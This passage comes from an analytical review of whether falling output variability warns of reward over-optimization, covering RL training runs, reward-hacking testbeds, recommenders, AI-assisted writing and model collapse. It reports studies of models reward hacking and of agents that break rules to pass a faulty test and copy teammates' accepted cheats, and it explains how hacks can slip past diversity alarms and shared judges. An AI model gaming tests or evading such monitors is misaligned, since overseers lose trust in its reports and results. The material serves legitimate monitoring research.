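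This is the best evidence of lead time so far, but entropy is only one of the alarm's three conditions. Another is prediction accuracy, which the flawed bonus directly rewards. The third is long episodes, which are a sign of failure because an episode ends early when the agent succeeds. If successful episodes take 20 steps, the average episode length can reach 47.5 steps only when the success rate is 8% or lower. The agent was therefore already completing few tasks when the alarm warned of total collapse.

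Entropy alone would have been a misleading warning sign. In another experiment, Wang trained the agent to imitate correct predictions instead of giving it a bonus for them. Entropy fell to 0.04, but success then rose from 28% to 59% between steps 65 and 72. In the collapsed runs, entropy later recovered to between 0.39 and 0.52 while success stayed at zero.

The narrowing was much clearer in the agent's actions. Wang replayed 12 episodes with a collapsed agent and 12 with a healthy agent of the same size. The collapsed agent repeated its previous action 93% of the time, compared with 21% for the healthy one, and visited 1.25 locations per episode instead of 4.6. Variety of actions might therefore be a better warning sign than policy entropy. However, the replay compared finished models, so it does not show whether the agent's actions became less varied before its success rate fell.

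### Entropy that rises, and entropy that falls all along

Entropy can also rise as a run fails. In *Diagnosing and Stabilizing RLVR Training through Entropy Dynamics*, YSS, Ren and colleagues (2026) trained two models with 4 billion parameters on three sets of problems. Reward collapsed between steps 160 and 600 in four combinations of model and problem set, and entropy rose sharply each time.

They then used a formula to predict how each token's update would change entropy. Leaving out the updates with a large predicted rise kept all four runs stable. Leaving out both these and the updates with a large predicted fall made all four collapse sooner than the original runs. One run collapsed at about step 250 instead of step 500.

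These interventions are good evidence that rising entropy contributes to this kind of collapse, and an alarm set for falling entropy would have missed it. However, the reward checked whether answers were correct, so score and quality fell together, which is not over-optimization. YSS and colleagues also chose settings that they knew would make training collapse, so we can't tell from their runs how often entropy rises harmlessly.

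*SFT Overtraining Predicts Rank Inversion via Entropy Collapse Under RLVR* (2026) describes a Qwen model that had gone through its supervised examples 5.8 times before reinforcement learning began. Between steps 50 and 200, one measure of its token entropy fell from 0.013 to 0.005 nats, and its pass@10 collapsed. The paper recommends monitoring entropy early in training, but because the two declines overlapped, the result does not show which came first. A DeepSeek model trained in the same way never reached such low entropy.

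*Exploring Data Scaling Trends and Effects in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) found that the entropy of a model's responses declined continuously during RLHF. A continuous decline gives developers no obvious point at which to raise an alarm.

*Predictable GRPO* (2026) calls a drop in entropy comparatively harmless if the proxy reward has already leveled off, and dangerous if the reward is still changing. "Dangerous" here means that the paper's formula for predicting the run may stop working, which is different from a loss of quality. The rule would also raise many false alarms, because entropy usually falls fastest while accuracy is still climbing, as the entropy–performance law describes.

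Timing comparisons between runs can also mislead, since a run that learns more slowly may lose entropy later only because it reaches high scores later. *Headroom-Drift Replay* (2026), which regards entropy collapse as a practical indicator of wider training failure, points out this problem. Its method of reusing earlier answers seemed to delay the collapse, so the paper compares runs at the same training score instead of the same step. Tests of a variability alarm need the same precaution, or a run may appear safe only because it is learning slowly.

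### Warning signs on a training dashboard

The most specific advice on lead time comes from Verma, whose book on reinforcement learning includes a catalog of failed runs. Most failures, Verma writes, show up on other measurements 30 to 100 steps before the reward visibly breaks. The book recommends watching five of them:

| Measurement | Warning sign | Suggested limit |
|---|---|---|
| Policy entropy | A steady slide from about 0.4 toward 0.05 or less | Below 0.10 for about 10 steps in a row |
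| Standard deviation of rewards | A fall toward zero | None given |
| KL divergence from the starting model | A sudden spike | About 0.5 |
| Size of the gradient | Spikes | Clip at 1.0 |
| Share of outputs with format errors | A steady rise | None given |

Falling entropy and falling reward spread are both losses of variability, so this advice supports the idea that lost variability is an early sign of over-optimization. Verma considers entropy the most predictive of the five.

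The limits are less reliable than the reasoning behind them. Verma offers them as starting points, "not universals", and the book's runs show why. The search agent that stopped improving had already completed three quarters of its entropy decline when it crossed 0.10, and the productive low-entropy run would also have triggered the alarm.

Reward spread also requires careful interpretation. In Wang's experiments, the dangerous bonus kept its spread. Every attempt soon earned the maximum on a different bonus, for reporting confidence, so its spread vanished and it did no clear harm during training.

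Verma also describes runs in which behavior became more erratic before failure. In four versions of a search agent trained with a different reward calculation, the number of turns per episode became erratic and spiked about 15 steps before the reward fell. An alarm for falling variability would have missed this change. Verma's rule of thumb is to act when the turn count exceeds 1.5 times its usual level. This rule doesn't measure variability, since two agents with the same average turn count could differ greatly in how much they vary.

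All of this evidence comes from one author using one or a few GPUs, relatively small models and few repeated runs. Verma found the turn-count signal by studying failed runs, so this doesn't show how often turn counts also spike in healthy runs. The book's graph of entropy in the search runs is interpolated between a few recorded points, so readers can't tell the exact order of events from it.

More importantly, these warnings come before a break in the reward, whereas during over-optimization the proxy reward keeps rising. Verma treats reward hacking separately and lists different signs for it. When a model exploits a reward by repeating itself, the reward holds steady or rises, KL divergence grows, the text turns into nonsense and a separate judge's score falls, usually between steps 50 and 150. When a model drifts too far from its starting point, the reward and KL divergence rise while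 held-out scores fall, usually between steps 100 and 300. Verma doesn't list policy entropy as a sign in either case. In one of Verma's runs, the reward climbed for 1,302 steps while accuracy fell, so waiting for the reward to break would not have caught the problem.

### A testbed with known onsets

To measure how early variability falls before reward hacking, researchers need to know when the hacking began. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Wang, Hao and colleagues, 2026) introduces a testbed for this purpose, called CHERRL. One language model gives each answer a clean score based on a list of criteria. A second judge adds 0.5 if the answer contains a particular feature unrelated to quality. Training uses the total, but the testbed records the clean score separately.

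The researchers tested four such biases: toward particular words, a blessing phrase, self-praise and a fixed format. They trained Qwen3-4B with each bias on each of two datasets, VerInstruct for following instructions and HealthBench for medical questions. Six of the eight runs led to reward hacking. The exceptions were the blessing phrase on VerInstruct and the fixed format on HealthBench.

They dated the onset of reward hacking using two measurements. The first is the average gap between the training score and the clean score, which equals half the share of answers that earn the bonus. The second is the share of high-scoring answers that contain the rewarded feature. Onset is the first step at which both measurements pass their thresholds. They repeated the calculation with 12 pairs of thresholds and took the most common result. By this definition, the feature is already common at onset.

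| Dataset | Onset steps in runs with hacking |
|---|---|
| VerInstruct | 116 (particular words), 301 (fixed format), 478 (self-praise) |
| HealthBench | 68, 91, 460 |

CHERRL's logs record the step, the prompt, the answer and the score. If they include several answers to each prompt, researchers could use them to calculate output diversity at every stage and see whether it drops before reward hacking begins. Calculating policy entropy would also require the model's token probabilities, which those four fields do not contain.

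A drop before onset would not be enough to show that the alarm works, because entropy and diversity often fall early in any run. An alarm that always went off at step 50 would precede all six onsets, by 18 to 428 steps, but it would also go off in the two runs without hacking. A useful alarm should go off earlier in runs that start hacking earlier, and should not go off in runs without hacking.

The two runs without hacking provide a small check on false alarms. If the size of the diversity drop were unrelated to hacking, these two runs would have the smallest drops by chance 1 time in 28. However, the researchers suspect that longer training might have led to hacking in these runs too, so a drop that looks like a false alarm could be a correct early warning. The models trained on the clean judge alone, one per dataset, give a better comparison.

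A test would also have to distinguish a drop in variability that comes before the hack from one that the hack causes. When a model learns to put the same rewarded phrase in every answer, the phrase itself makes the answers more alike in wording. Researchers should therefore measure diversity both with and without the rewarded feature.

One early signal found in CHERRL does not involve variability. In the first 60 steps, before any hacking, Wang and colleagues measured how much more often the rewarded feature appeared in good answers than in poor ones. The stronger this association, the sooner hacking tended to begin. The rank correlation calculated from their six results is −0.83. Six runs is a small sample, and the method requires knowing which feature the judge favors, but the signal was available up to several hundred steps before hacking began.

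On HealthBench, the starting model scored 42.8, a model trained on the clean judge scored 47.4, and the three models that hacked their reward scored 44.4, 43.2 and 36.1. Two of the hacked models missed most of the improvement that the clean judge produced but still scored slightly higher than the starting model. An alarm for hacking and an alarm for declining quality may therefore need to go off at different times.

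### Predicting the onset before training starts

*SimHack* (Deng, Bie and Ponomareva, 2026) tries to predict reward hacking before a run begins. The authors trained models on LeetCode programming problems in environments with known loopholes, and defined onset as the first step at which at least half of the attempts exploit a loophole. Their dataset contains 325 runs with models of 0.6 and 4 billion parameters.

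SimHack is a simulator that tracks, for each problem, the probabilities that the model will solve it correctly, exploit the loophole or do something else. At each simulated step, it draws a set of attempts and updates the probabilities using patterns learned from earlier runs. An exploit on one problem can make exploits on other problems more likely.

The researchers fitted the simulator to ten runs of the smaller model, then predicted onsets for the larger model under eight new combinations of training settings. The predicted median onset was off by 11.3% on average, and the rank correlation between predicted and actual onsets was 0.85. By comparison, predicting the median of five real runs from five others with the same settings gave an error of 23.5%. For an onset at step 200, these errors would be about 23 and 47 steps.

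If a developer can estimate the onset of hacking from small earlier runs, a live variability alarm is worth adding only if it improves on that estimate. SimHack also has uses that an alarm lacks, such as choosing a different order of training problems. Deng and colleagues used it this way and delayed hacking by 96.6%.

SimHack depends on detecting the exploit reliably in the earlier runs, so it helps little with a flaw nobody has noticed. A general measure such as output diversity would be most valuable for such flaws. The onset of hacking also varied widely between repeated runs with the same settings. A model's initial hacking rate was not enough to predict the onset, and some models that hacked more at the start took longer to reach the 50% mark.

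### Image generators and a legal model

Reward hacking and lost variety also occur together in image generators. *GARDO* (He, Ye and colleagues, 2025) describes models that raise their proxy scores while real image quality declines and diversity collapses. In one example, the reward measured only whether software could read the words in a picture. When asked for a storefront with a name on it, the model produced noisy, unrealistic images with blurred backgrounds.

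These cases support the claim that loss of variability and reward hacking occur together, but they do not show which came first. The researchers also used a toy problem with several groups of high-scoring outputs. With a weak KL penalty, the model concentrated on only some of those groups. This loss of diversity can also happen with a sound reward, so the experiment can't link it to reward hacking.

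A legal example shows how a model can become more uniform by running into a limit. In *Better Call Reward*, Sahoo and Shenk (2026) trained Qwen3-8B on yes-or-no legal questions with a reward for citations, legal terms and length, regardless of whether the answer was right. On 320 test questions, the share of responses with a properly formatted answer fell from 90% to 11%, and overall accuracy fell from 50% to 7%.

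Responses grew from an average of 107 words to 193, and most ended up near the limit of 256 tokens, so their lengths varied much less. The standard deviation, estimated from the reported margins of error, fell from about 61 words to 24. But the paper gives this comparison only for the beginning and end of training, and the rise in average length was a more obvious warning. In the logs, the average response grew from 136 tokens at step 5 to about 250 over the second half of the run.

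Sahoo and Shenk interpret the result as learned abstention, but they acknowledge that the token limit could also explain it. The model had to put its answer at the end, so a long response could be cut off before the answer appeared. Testing the trained model with a higher limit would help show which explanation is right.

Narrowing might show up as similarity inside the network before it is obvious in the text. In *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics*, Huang, Xia and colleagues (2026) found that answers with more similar hidden states (the lists of numbers a model computes while processing text) received more similar rewards. Late in reinforcement learning, responses to the same prompt also grew more alike, and the reward model often gave them nearly identical scores.

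Rising similarity does not by itself show that the model has settled on a hack, because good answers can converge too. The researchers grouped these answers by human preference, which does not test whether hacked answers are more alike than good ones. Nobody has shown that hidden-state similarity gives earlier warning than output diversity.

### Comparing variability with direct signals

The most direct way to detect over-optimization is to score some of the model's answers with a trusted measure, called the gold reward, throughout training. Developers can then put the proxy and gold rewards on a comparable scale and track the proxy–gold gap, which is how much more the proxy reward has risen than the gold reward.

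The gap can grow while quality is still improving. In the earlier example with four outputs, the gap has already grown by 0.36 at λ = 0.45, while gold reward is still rising. It has grown by 0.57 when gold reward peaks and by 0.98 at λ = 1. Nothing about the gap marks the peak, so developers need to look at gold reward as well.

Sahoo and Shenk also tracked the correlation between proxy and gold reward over recent answers. This correlation is closely related to the covariance condition, under which gold reward falls once its covariance with the proxy turns negative. In principle, the correlation could weaken before gold reward peaks, giving some warning. In the legal run, it stayed near zero while the proxy rose, which showed early on that the proxy was not selecting for correct answers.

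Estimating a correlation takes a fair number of trusted scores. With 100 independent answers and no true correlation, the estimate is typically off by about 0.1, and halving that error takes 400 answers. Pooling answers to different prompts can also distort the estimate. If easy questions tend to get long answers, length and correctness may appear related even though making an answer longer does not improve it.

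Direct signals are also only as reliable as the gold reward. In the legal experiment, a correct answer scored 1, a wrong answer −1 and no answer 0. Based on the test results, the average gold reward fell only from about 0.10 before training to 0.035 afterward, although accuracy fell by 43 percentage points, because the model had stopped giving wrong answers as well as right ones. The share of responses containing an answer would have shown the problem much more clearly.

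Disagreement between reward models is easier to obtain than gold scores and can substitute for them. He et al. compare an image's rank within a batch under the proxy with its rank under two other reward models. An image that beats 95% of the batch on the proxy but only 40% on average under the other two is suspicious. They apply the KL penalty to only the most suspicious images, about 10% of the batch, and report that this was enough to prevent reward hacking. Developers can use this check to find particular outputs to inspect, which they can't do from a fall in diversity because diversity is measured over the whole set.

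The strongest claim of early warning comes from testing what the model has learned about its reward. In *Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation*, Beigi, Jin and Huang (2026) trained models to write programs that had to pass flawed automatic tests. They measured whether a model could tell if a program was correct, predict whether the tests would accept it, and reason about cases where the tests accepted incorrect programs or rejected correct ones. Scores on their direct measure of these abilities predicted when hacking would begin and how severe it would become, even while visible hacking was still rare.

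This ability is more clearly connected to reward hacking than variability is, since a model that can tell passing from being correct can more easily exploit the difference. Suppressing the related activity inside the network also reduced hacking. But the ability persisted when Beigi and colleagues used gold reward to suppress open hacking, so a high score can mean that a model is able to hack but isn't doing so.

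Output diversity is still practical to monitor because developers can measure it without gold scores or knowledge of the flaw. But it loses much of its value as a sign if they also reward the model for being diverse. In experiments on grade-school math, *Post-training Large Language Models for Diverse High-Quality Responses* combined a reward for correct final answers with a reward for diversity. The model learned to give the correct answer first and then add random text. When the researchers weighted diversity by how well a response matched the prompt's topic, the model added random text that seemed related to the question. The hack raised measured diversity, so a check for falling variability would have missed it.

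## Loss of variety in systems steered by AI

Recommenders, writing assistants and AI judges influence the choices of whole groups of people and agents. Over-optimization could therefore reduce variety across a group even if no single model's outputs look narrow. Researchers have found losses of variety in music, writing and science, but have rarely checked whether harm followed. Sometimes a group becomes more varied even though each member becomes less varied.

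### The feedback loop in recommenders

A recommender predicts what people will like from what they chose before. Once it is running, many of those choices are responses to its own recommendations:

1. The system ranks items for each user.
2. Users mostly choose items near the top of the list.
3. The system records these choices as evidence of what users like.
4. Developers retrain the system on this record, which moves similar items further up the list.

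*How Algorithmic Confounding in Recommendation Systems Increases Homogeneity and Decreases Utility* (Chaney, Stewart and Engelhardt, 2017) simulated this loop with 100 users and ten new items per round. Each item had a fixed usefulness, or utility, to each user. Users could judge about 98% of it in advance, but they also favored items near the top of the list. Under the simulation's formula, a user chose the item in tenth place over the item in first place only if it looked more than six times as useful.

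The researchers compared four common types of recommender with random recommendations and with ideal ones based on true utility. To measure how alike two users were, they divided the number of items both had chosen by the number at least one had chosen. For example, two users with ten items each and five in common score 5/15, or 0.33. People with similar tastes should make some of the same choices, so the researchers compared each score with the score under ideal recommendations.

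Recommenders that trained only once made users slightly too alike, and the effect then faded. When the recommenders retrained every round, all four types made users more alike than ideal recommendations would have, and similarity kept growing without a matching gain in utility. Users who got less utility than they would have from ideal recommendations tended to be those whose choices had become most like other people's.

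In this simulation, loss of variety came with worse results for some users, but Chaney and colleagues did not show that the loss of variety came first. Both problems may come from treating influenced choices as if they reflected only users' preferences. In a preliminary test, reweighting the data to correct for this influence raised utility and made users less alike.

### Podcast recommendations on Spotify

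*The Engagement-Diversity Connection* (Holtz, Carterette and colleagues, 2020) reports a test of personalized recommendations on 852,937 Spotify subscribers in 17 countries who had never streamed a podcast on the service. For two weeks in 2019, each subscriber saw a shelf of ten podcasts. For one group, a neural network chose the podcasts, based mainly on each person's music history. The other group saw the podcasts most popular with people of the same age group, gender and country.

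The researchers measured each listener's variety as the entropy of their streams across 13 categories, such as comedy and true crime. They also measured how much listeners differed from one another.

| Measure | Change with personalization |
|---|---|
| Podcast streams per user | +28.9% |
| Variety per listener | −11.5% |
| Variety per user, counting non-listeners as zero | +21.2% |
| Differences between listeners | +6.0% |

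Individual variety fell while variety across the group rose because personalization sent people to different niches, much as if each agent kept to its own route.

The third row of the table rises only because personalization persuaded more people to try a podcast, which gave them a score above zero. This also makes the second row harder to interpret, since the two groups of listeners contained different kinds of people. But Holtz and colleagues estimate that variety also fell, by 0.07 nats, among people who would have listened with or without personalization.

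The experiment does not link this narrowing to any harm, and some people may just have found a show they liked. It did not measure whether people stayed with Spotify, and its effects shrank quickly once it ended. It also did not test the feedback loop, because the recommendations did not change during the experiment and Spotify hid the shelf after a user's first podcast.

Whether recommendations raise or lower variety also depends on the setting. Holtz and colleagues cite an experiment by Lee and Hosanagar in which recommendations maintained or increased individual variety but reduced variety across the group. *Follow the guides* (2021) found that algorithmic and editorial recommendations on music platforms can have opposite effects on variety, depending on the type of user.

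### Does narrow listening predict who leaves?

*Algorithmic Effects on the Diversity of Consumption on Spotify* (Anderson, Maystre and colleagues, 2020) is the closest test of whether variety predicts an outcome that the score misses. Recommenders often optimize for engagement, such as the number of songs played. This observational study tested whether variety in listening predicted who would stay or subscribe among people with the same level of engagement.

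The researchers represented each song as a vector, placing songs that often appear on the same playlists close together. A listener's score was the average similarity between their songs and the center of their collection. Unlike simple counts, this method accounts for two Beatles songs being more alike than a funk song and a Gregorian chant. The researchers measured tens of millions of users in July 2018, grouped them by number of songs played, and checked on them a year later.

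The table shows how far each group was from the overall average, in percentage points:

| Group and outcome | Narrowest listeners | Most diverse listeners |
|---|---|---|
| Least active subscribers: left Spotify | 30 above | 5 above |
| Highly active subscribers: left Spotify | 3 above | 7 below |
| Most active free users: bought a subscription | 3 above | 38 above |

Among the more active subscribers, variety was more closely related to staying subscribed than activity was. A company that tracked only engagement would therefore have missed useful information about who was likely to leave.

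The study is good evidence that variety can predict a later outcome, but not that a loss of variety gives early warning. It compares people with different listening habits, much as the pulse study compared older adults with different levels of complexity. Those habits were fairly stable, with a correlation of 0.72 from one month to the next and 0.56 after a year. Diverse listeners may also be more enthusiastic about music, as Anderson and colleagues acknowledge. A better test would follow each listener month by month and check whether variety falls before the person leaves and before activity falls.

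Anderson and colleagues found that people's algorithm-driven listening on Spotify was usually less diverse than what they chose themselves, and that people whose listening became more diverse relied less on algorithms. People may turn to recommendations when they want more of the same, so these findings don't establish that recommendations narrow listening. Neither of the two Spotify studies shows that recommendations made anyone leave.

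### Writing with AI help

AI can improve individual pieces of writing while making them more alike. Skobelev and colleagues cite two examples. Doshi and Hauser (2024) found that generative AI raised the ratings of individual stories but made the stories more similar. Padmakumar and He (2024) found that people wrote less diverse essays when they used InstructGPT, an early OpenAI model trained to follow instructions.

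The loss of variety seems to depend on how people use the AI. In *The Value, Benefits, and Concerns of Generative AI-Powered Assistance in Writing* (2024), articles on a given topic varied less among people who had ChatGPT generate content than among other participants, whatever the writing task.

Individual writers may also not notice the loss. *Echoes in AI* (2025) cites a study in which each person's AI-assisted ideas were as diverse as unassisted ones, but different people's ideas were more alike. Using different assistants may not solve this, since models from different developers often give similar answers.

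The meta-analysis *Generative AI and Creativity* (2025) combined six comparisons with 1,017 participants. Working with AI reduced the diversity of ideas by 0.86 standard deviations (95% confidence interval 0.40 to 1.33). Removing one outlier lowered the estimate to 0.66. The direction of the effect is therefore fairly well supported, but its size is uncertain. *Dynamics of Collective Diversity in Human-AI Co-Creation for Creative Tasks* (2026) notes that existing studies cover only a few fixed combinations of AI systems, tasks and users.

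These results show that variety fell, but not that harm followed. In Doshi and Hauser's study, the ratings of individual stories improved. Less variety could still do harm when someone chooses among many pieces. Suppose the quality of ten stories varies independently with a standard deviation of 1 point. The best of them will be about 1.5 points above average. If AI raises the average by 0.3 points but shrinks the standard deviation to 0.7, the best story will be only about 1.4 points above the old average. An editor who publishes only the best story would be slightly worse off, even though the average story improved.

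### Research topics in science

Hao, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Artificial Intelligence Tools Expand Scientists' Impact but Contract Science's Focus*, found a similar conflict between individual and collective results. They used a language model to identify papers that applied AI methods among 41.3 million published in six natural sciences between 1980 and 2025. Scientists who used AI published about three times as many papers a year as those who did not, and received almost five times as many citations.

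The researchers measured variety by placing papers in a space where similar papers are close together. They then compared the width of the region covered by samples of AI-assisted papers with the width covered by samples of other papers. The region for AI-assisted papers was 4.63% narrower. Papers that cited the same AI-assisted work were also 22% less likely to cite one another, which suggests that fewer of them built on each other's results. The most likely reason for the narrowing is that AI tools work best where data are plentiful, so scientists use them on those topics.

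The 4.63% difference is not enough to support the paper's claim that the range of topics science studies is shrinking. AI-assisted papers made up only 0.75% of the total. They could be narrower as a group and still add to what science covers, if the other research continued. Most of the evidence also concerns older machine learning methods rather than language models.

Hao and colleagues do not show that AI caused the narrowing or that scientific progress suffered, and so far the narrowing has no demonstrated link to harm. *Does Artificial Intelligence Advance Science?* (2026) found that papers using AI tended to be more novel and more cited, though this depended on how they used it. Both findings can be true, since individually novel papers can still cluster around a few topics.

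### Models trained on their own output

According to Skobelev and colleagues, Shumailov and colleagues (2024) found that repeatedly training models on text from earlier models removes the tails of the original distribution, which contain its least common examples.

Models trained on the output of earlier models can lose variety by chance alone. Suppose each new model learns from 1,000 examples produced by the previous one and reproduces their frequencies. If a case makes up one in 1,000 of the original examples, there is a 37% chance that it will be missing from the next set. If it is missing, the model trained on that set will never produce it, so no later model can learn it.

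| Original share of examples | Chance it is gone after 1 generation | Chance it is gone after 10 generations |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | Almost zero | Almost zero |
| 1 in 100 | Less than 0.01% | 18% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 37% | 84% |

Over the same ten generations, the chance that two randomly chosen examples differ falls by only about 1% on average. An overall measure of diversity would therefore hardly change even as most of the rarest cases disappeared. Nothing in this process favors common options, unlike in the *Entropy Collapse* model.

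This calculation exaggerates how permanent the losses are, because real language models can produce examples they have never seen and developers can add fresh human data. It does show why a drop in average diversity could be a late warning. A model that no longer generates medical cases of a rare disease, for example, has already become worse for patients who have it. The loss of variety and the harm occur together, and developers would need to track rare cases separately to notice either.

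### Agents that adapt to an AI judge

*Multimodal Evaluator Preference Collapse* (Liu, 2026) describes an agent that settled on one strategy because an AI judge preferred it. The agent put one of 11 instructions before each task, such as to work step by step. The judge, GPT-4o, compared each answer with a step-by-step answer. A win raised the chosen instruction's weight by 8%, and a loss lowered it by 4%. In a single run, the step-by-step instruction reportedly held 48% of the total weight after 16 rounds.

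The procedure as described cannot produce that figure. If all the instructions start with equal weight, even 16 wins in a row would raise one instruction's weight from 9% to only about 26%. Liu also reports some concentration with a judge that chose at random, which is also more than the procedure allows in 16 rounds.

A follow-up paper, *A Diagnostic Framework and Multi-Evaluator Audit of Evaluator-Driven Preference Dynamics* (Liu, 2026), gives more reasons for caution. Liu repeated a test of whether preferences learned on one kind of task carry over to another. The effect was strong in all eight runs in May, exactly zero in all eight runs in June, and strong again on June 27 through a different service. Liu attributes the zeros to an unannounced update to GPT-4o, but a technical fault seems at least as likely.

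In the same paper, answers written under one instruction were hardly more alike than answers written under different instructions, so narrowing the choice of instructions may not have narrowed the answers much. When the DeepSeek model judged its own answers, the concentration of strategies had almost no correlation with accuracy (−0.04). These experiments therefore show no link between strategy collapse and harm.

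*Are We Measuring Strategy or Phrasing?* (2026) gives clearer evidence that an AI judge can hide a loss of variety. Researchers trained a model on mathematics and rewarded it for using different approaches, as scored by a Qwen model. Variety still fell, by 18% according to the Qwen judge and by 38% according to a GPT judge not used in training. A developer who used the same judge for training and monitoring would have seen less than half of the fall.

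### Cheating that spreads between agents

A bad strategy can also spread through a group of agents without further training. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments with 20,111 agents based on six commercial models. The agents worked on programming problems in which one test was wrong, so correct code always failed it. Their instructions prohibited code aimed at particular tests, so they could pass the faulty test only by breaking this rule. If they could not complete the task, they were supposed to report the problem.

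Only 7% of agents cheated when working alone. In teams that shared a record of their work, 94% cheated after seeing a teammate's cheat marked as accepted, compared with 4% of those who saw only honest work. Agents seem to have learned from the record both how to cheat and that cheating was allowed. Marking the same cheat as rejected reduced copying, but 34% of agents still cheated after an AI reviewer had rejected nearly every cheat they saw. Models also differed, and Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw an accepted cheat.

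Vaid built 12 networks of 256 agents, each with one planted cheater, to study how cheating spreads in larger groups. Agents could see the previous work of six neighbors, with no label marking it as accepted. The share of cheaters rose from 11% to 30% over three rounds when honest agents stayed silent, but reached only 12% when they posted warnings. The cheating did not carry over to a second problem, on which all 3,055 agents followed the rule.

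The study did not measure diversity, but an alarm for falling variety could miss this spread of cheating for two reasons. First, every cheater wrote original code in the one experiment where Vaid checked, so the programs could still look varied. Second, the mix of honest and dishonest behavior becomes more varied at first. As the share of cheaters rises from 11% to 30%, the entropy of the choice between honesty and cheating rises from 0.35 to 0.61 nats. It starts to fall only when more than half of the agents cheat. At 94% cheating, it is 0.23 nats, almost the same as the 0.25 nats at 7%, so this measure barely distinguishes a mostly honest group from a mostly dishonest one.

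## False alarms, missed cases and how far an alarm can be trusted

Variability can fall when nothing is wrong, and a model can be over-optimized while its answers remain varied. How far a developer should trust an alarm depends on how often each of these happens and on how common over-optimization is.

### Harmless causes of a drop

Training is supposed to remove wrong answers, and removing them makes a model's answers more alike. Measuring diversity among the correct answers separately, as Karouzos and colleagues did for the Olmo 3 models, shows whether those have become more alike too.

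Some tasks have only one right answer, so any variety in the final answer is a mistake. *Task-Dependent Evaluation of LLM Output Homogenization* sorts tasks into eight types by the kind of variety a user would want:

| Type of task | Example | Variety to expect |
|---|---|---|
| One correct answer | What is the largest Spanish-speaking country? | None |
| Several correct answers | Name one Spanish-speaking country | Different correct answers |
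| Random choice | Roll a make-believe die | Different numbers |
| Problem with a checkable solution | How many divisors does 196 have? | Different methods, same result |
| Open-ended problem or design | Design a comfortable room that uses little energy | Different solutions |
| Factual explanation | Why is Isaac Newton famous? | Different facts and perspectives |
| Creative writing | Tell me a riddle | Different plots, tones or themes |
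| Advice or opinion | What is a good Mother's Day gift? | Different views |

The researchers sampled five answers to each prompt. On questions with one correct answer, high temperatures and general requests for diversity produced about two different answers on average. If training later reduced that number to one, the model would have improved.

A mixed set of prompts can therefore produce a false alarm. Suppose half the prompts have one correct answer and the rest are open-ended. If training reduces the number of different answers from two to one on the first half and leaves it at four on the second, the average falls by 17%, from 3 to 2.5, although the model has lost no useful variety. Developers can check for this by reporting each type of task separately. They should sort the prompts by hand before training, because the commercial models in the study sorted only about 85% of prompts correctly,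 and the open-weight models about 50%.

Taking the type of task into account also improves the measurement. In a small study, 11 people judged whether the answers in each of 105 pairs differed in a way that mattered. When language models were given the differences that counted for each type of task, their judgments correlated with people's at 0.90 to 0.94. Variety of vocabulary correlated with people's judgments at only 0.25 on questions with one correct answer. Each type of task had just 15 pairs, so the figures for single types are rough.

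Developers sometimes narrow a model's behavior on purpose, for example to make it use one format for reports or decline dangerous requests the same way every time. In preliminary experiments, the same researchers adapted a diversity-rewarding training method to suppress diversity where users want consistency. To check whether a drop in variability was intended, developers can remove the required features from the outputs and measure the variability that remains. If every medical answer has to open with the same warning, for example, they should compare the answers without it. They also need to write down the intended changes before training, since it is easy to decide afterward that any drop was intended.

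A change in temperature, chat template or embedding model can also lower the measured diversity. Keeping one old model unchanged and sampling it again at every evaluation is a good safeguard. If the old model's embedding distance falls from 0.30 to 0.27 while that of the model in training falls from 0.30 to 0.24, about half of the apparent loss comes from the measurement.

### Over-optimization without a drop

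A model can repeat one idea in many wordings. When researchers asked several leading models for a metaphor about time, most answers compared time to a river. A developer who counted distinct words could see plenty of variety and miss the repetition.

A hack can also take many forms. The cheating agents in Vaid's experiments, for instance, each wrote original code. In *Diversity-Incentivized Exploration for Versatile Reasoning*, Hu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) found a hack that works by producing varied answers. They trained models on mathematics and added a bonus for answers that differed from the model's other answers to the same problem. One version compared the wording, and the other counted formulas unique to each answer.

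When wrong answers could earn the diversity bonus, the model wrote much longer responses, which earned more of the bonus, and its test accuracy dropped sharply. Penalizing length stopped the growth but did not restore accuracy. Giving the bonus only to correct answers worked much better. An alarm for falling diversity would probably have missed the failed runs, because the model earned the bonus by raising measured diversity.

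An average can also hide a hack that affects few prompts. Suppose 5% of prompts ask for legal advice, and a model starts giving the same flawed answer to all of them. If the average embedding distance was 0.30, it falls only to 0.285. In the earlier example, the range for a new sound run extended down to 0.24, so this drop would look normal. Measuring each subject separately would expose the problem if the developer had included legal prompts.

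### Training on the alarm

Many developers now train models to keep entropy or diversity high. *PAEC* (Yang, Liu and colleagues, 2026), for example, describes a method that finds the positions in an answer where the model spreads its probability over several plausible next tokens. The method measures the average entropy at those positions over the first training steps and sets a floor at a fixed fraction of that average. When entropy drops below the floor, the method applies a penalty that grows with the square of the shortfall. It also gives a small reward for entropy at those positions throughout training.

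Developers have good reasons to keep entropy above a floor during training. On five sets of mathematics problems, a small Qwen model trained this way averaged 41.6% with majority voting over several answers, compared with 35.5% under ordinary GRPO. But if entropy starts at 0.5 nats and the floor is 0.4, an alarm set to go off at 0.2 will rarely sound, whether the reward is good or badly flawed.

A measure is evidence of a problem only if it tends to differ when the problem is present. Once training directly pushes diversity up, measured diversity mainly reflects the strength of that push. Training may also raise the number without making the model more varied in any useful sense, an example of Goodhart's law.

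The bonus Hu and colleagues use can change which policies are best, despite their theorem that it can't. Under their formula, the total bonus reduces to the diversity of the finished answer, so two correct answers that were equally good without the bonus can receive different totals. A policy that always gives the less varied answer is then no longer optimal. Because the bonus is a second reward, a model can exploit it like any other.

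Developers who train on one measure of diversity should monitor a different one. The second measure will be less useful if it relies on the same embeddings or the same AI judge, because the model may have learned to exploit flaws that both measures share.

### How often an alarm would be right

Suppose a developer tests 1,000 checkpoints, which are copies of models saved during training, and 5% of them are over-optimized. The alarm has a sensitivity of 80%, so it goes off for 40 of the 50 over-optimized checkpoints. Its false-alarm rate is 20%, so it also goes off for 190 of the 950 sound ones, and only 40 of the 230 alarms are correct.

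The developer then runs a second, independent test on those 230 checkpoints, with a sensitivity of 80% and a false-alarm rate of 5%:

| | Over-optimized | Sound | Share over-optimized |
|---|---|---|---|
| All checkpoints | 50 | 950 | 5% |
| First alarm goes off | 40 | 190 | 17% |
| Second test agrees | 32 | 9.5 | 77% |

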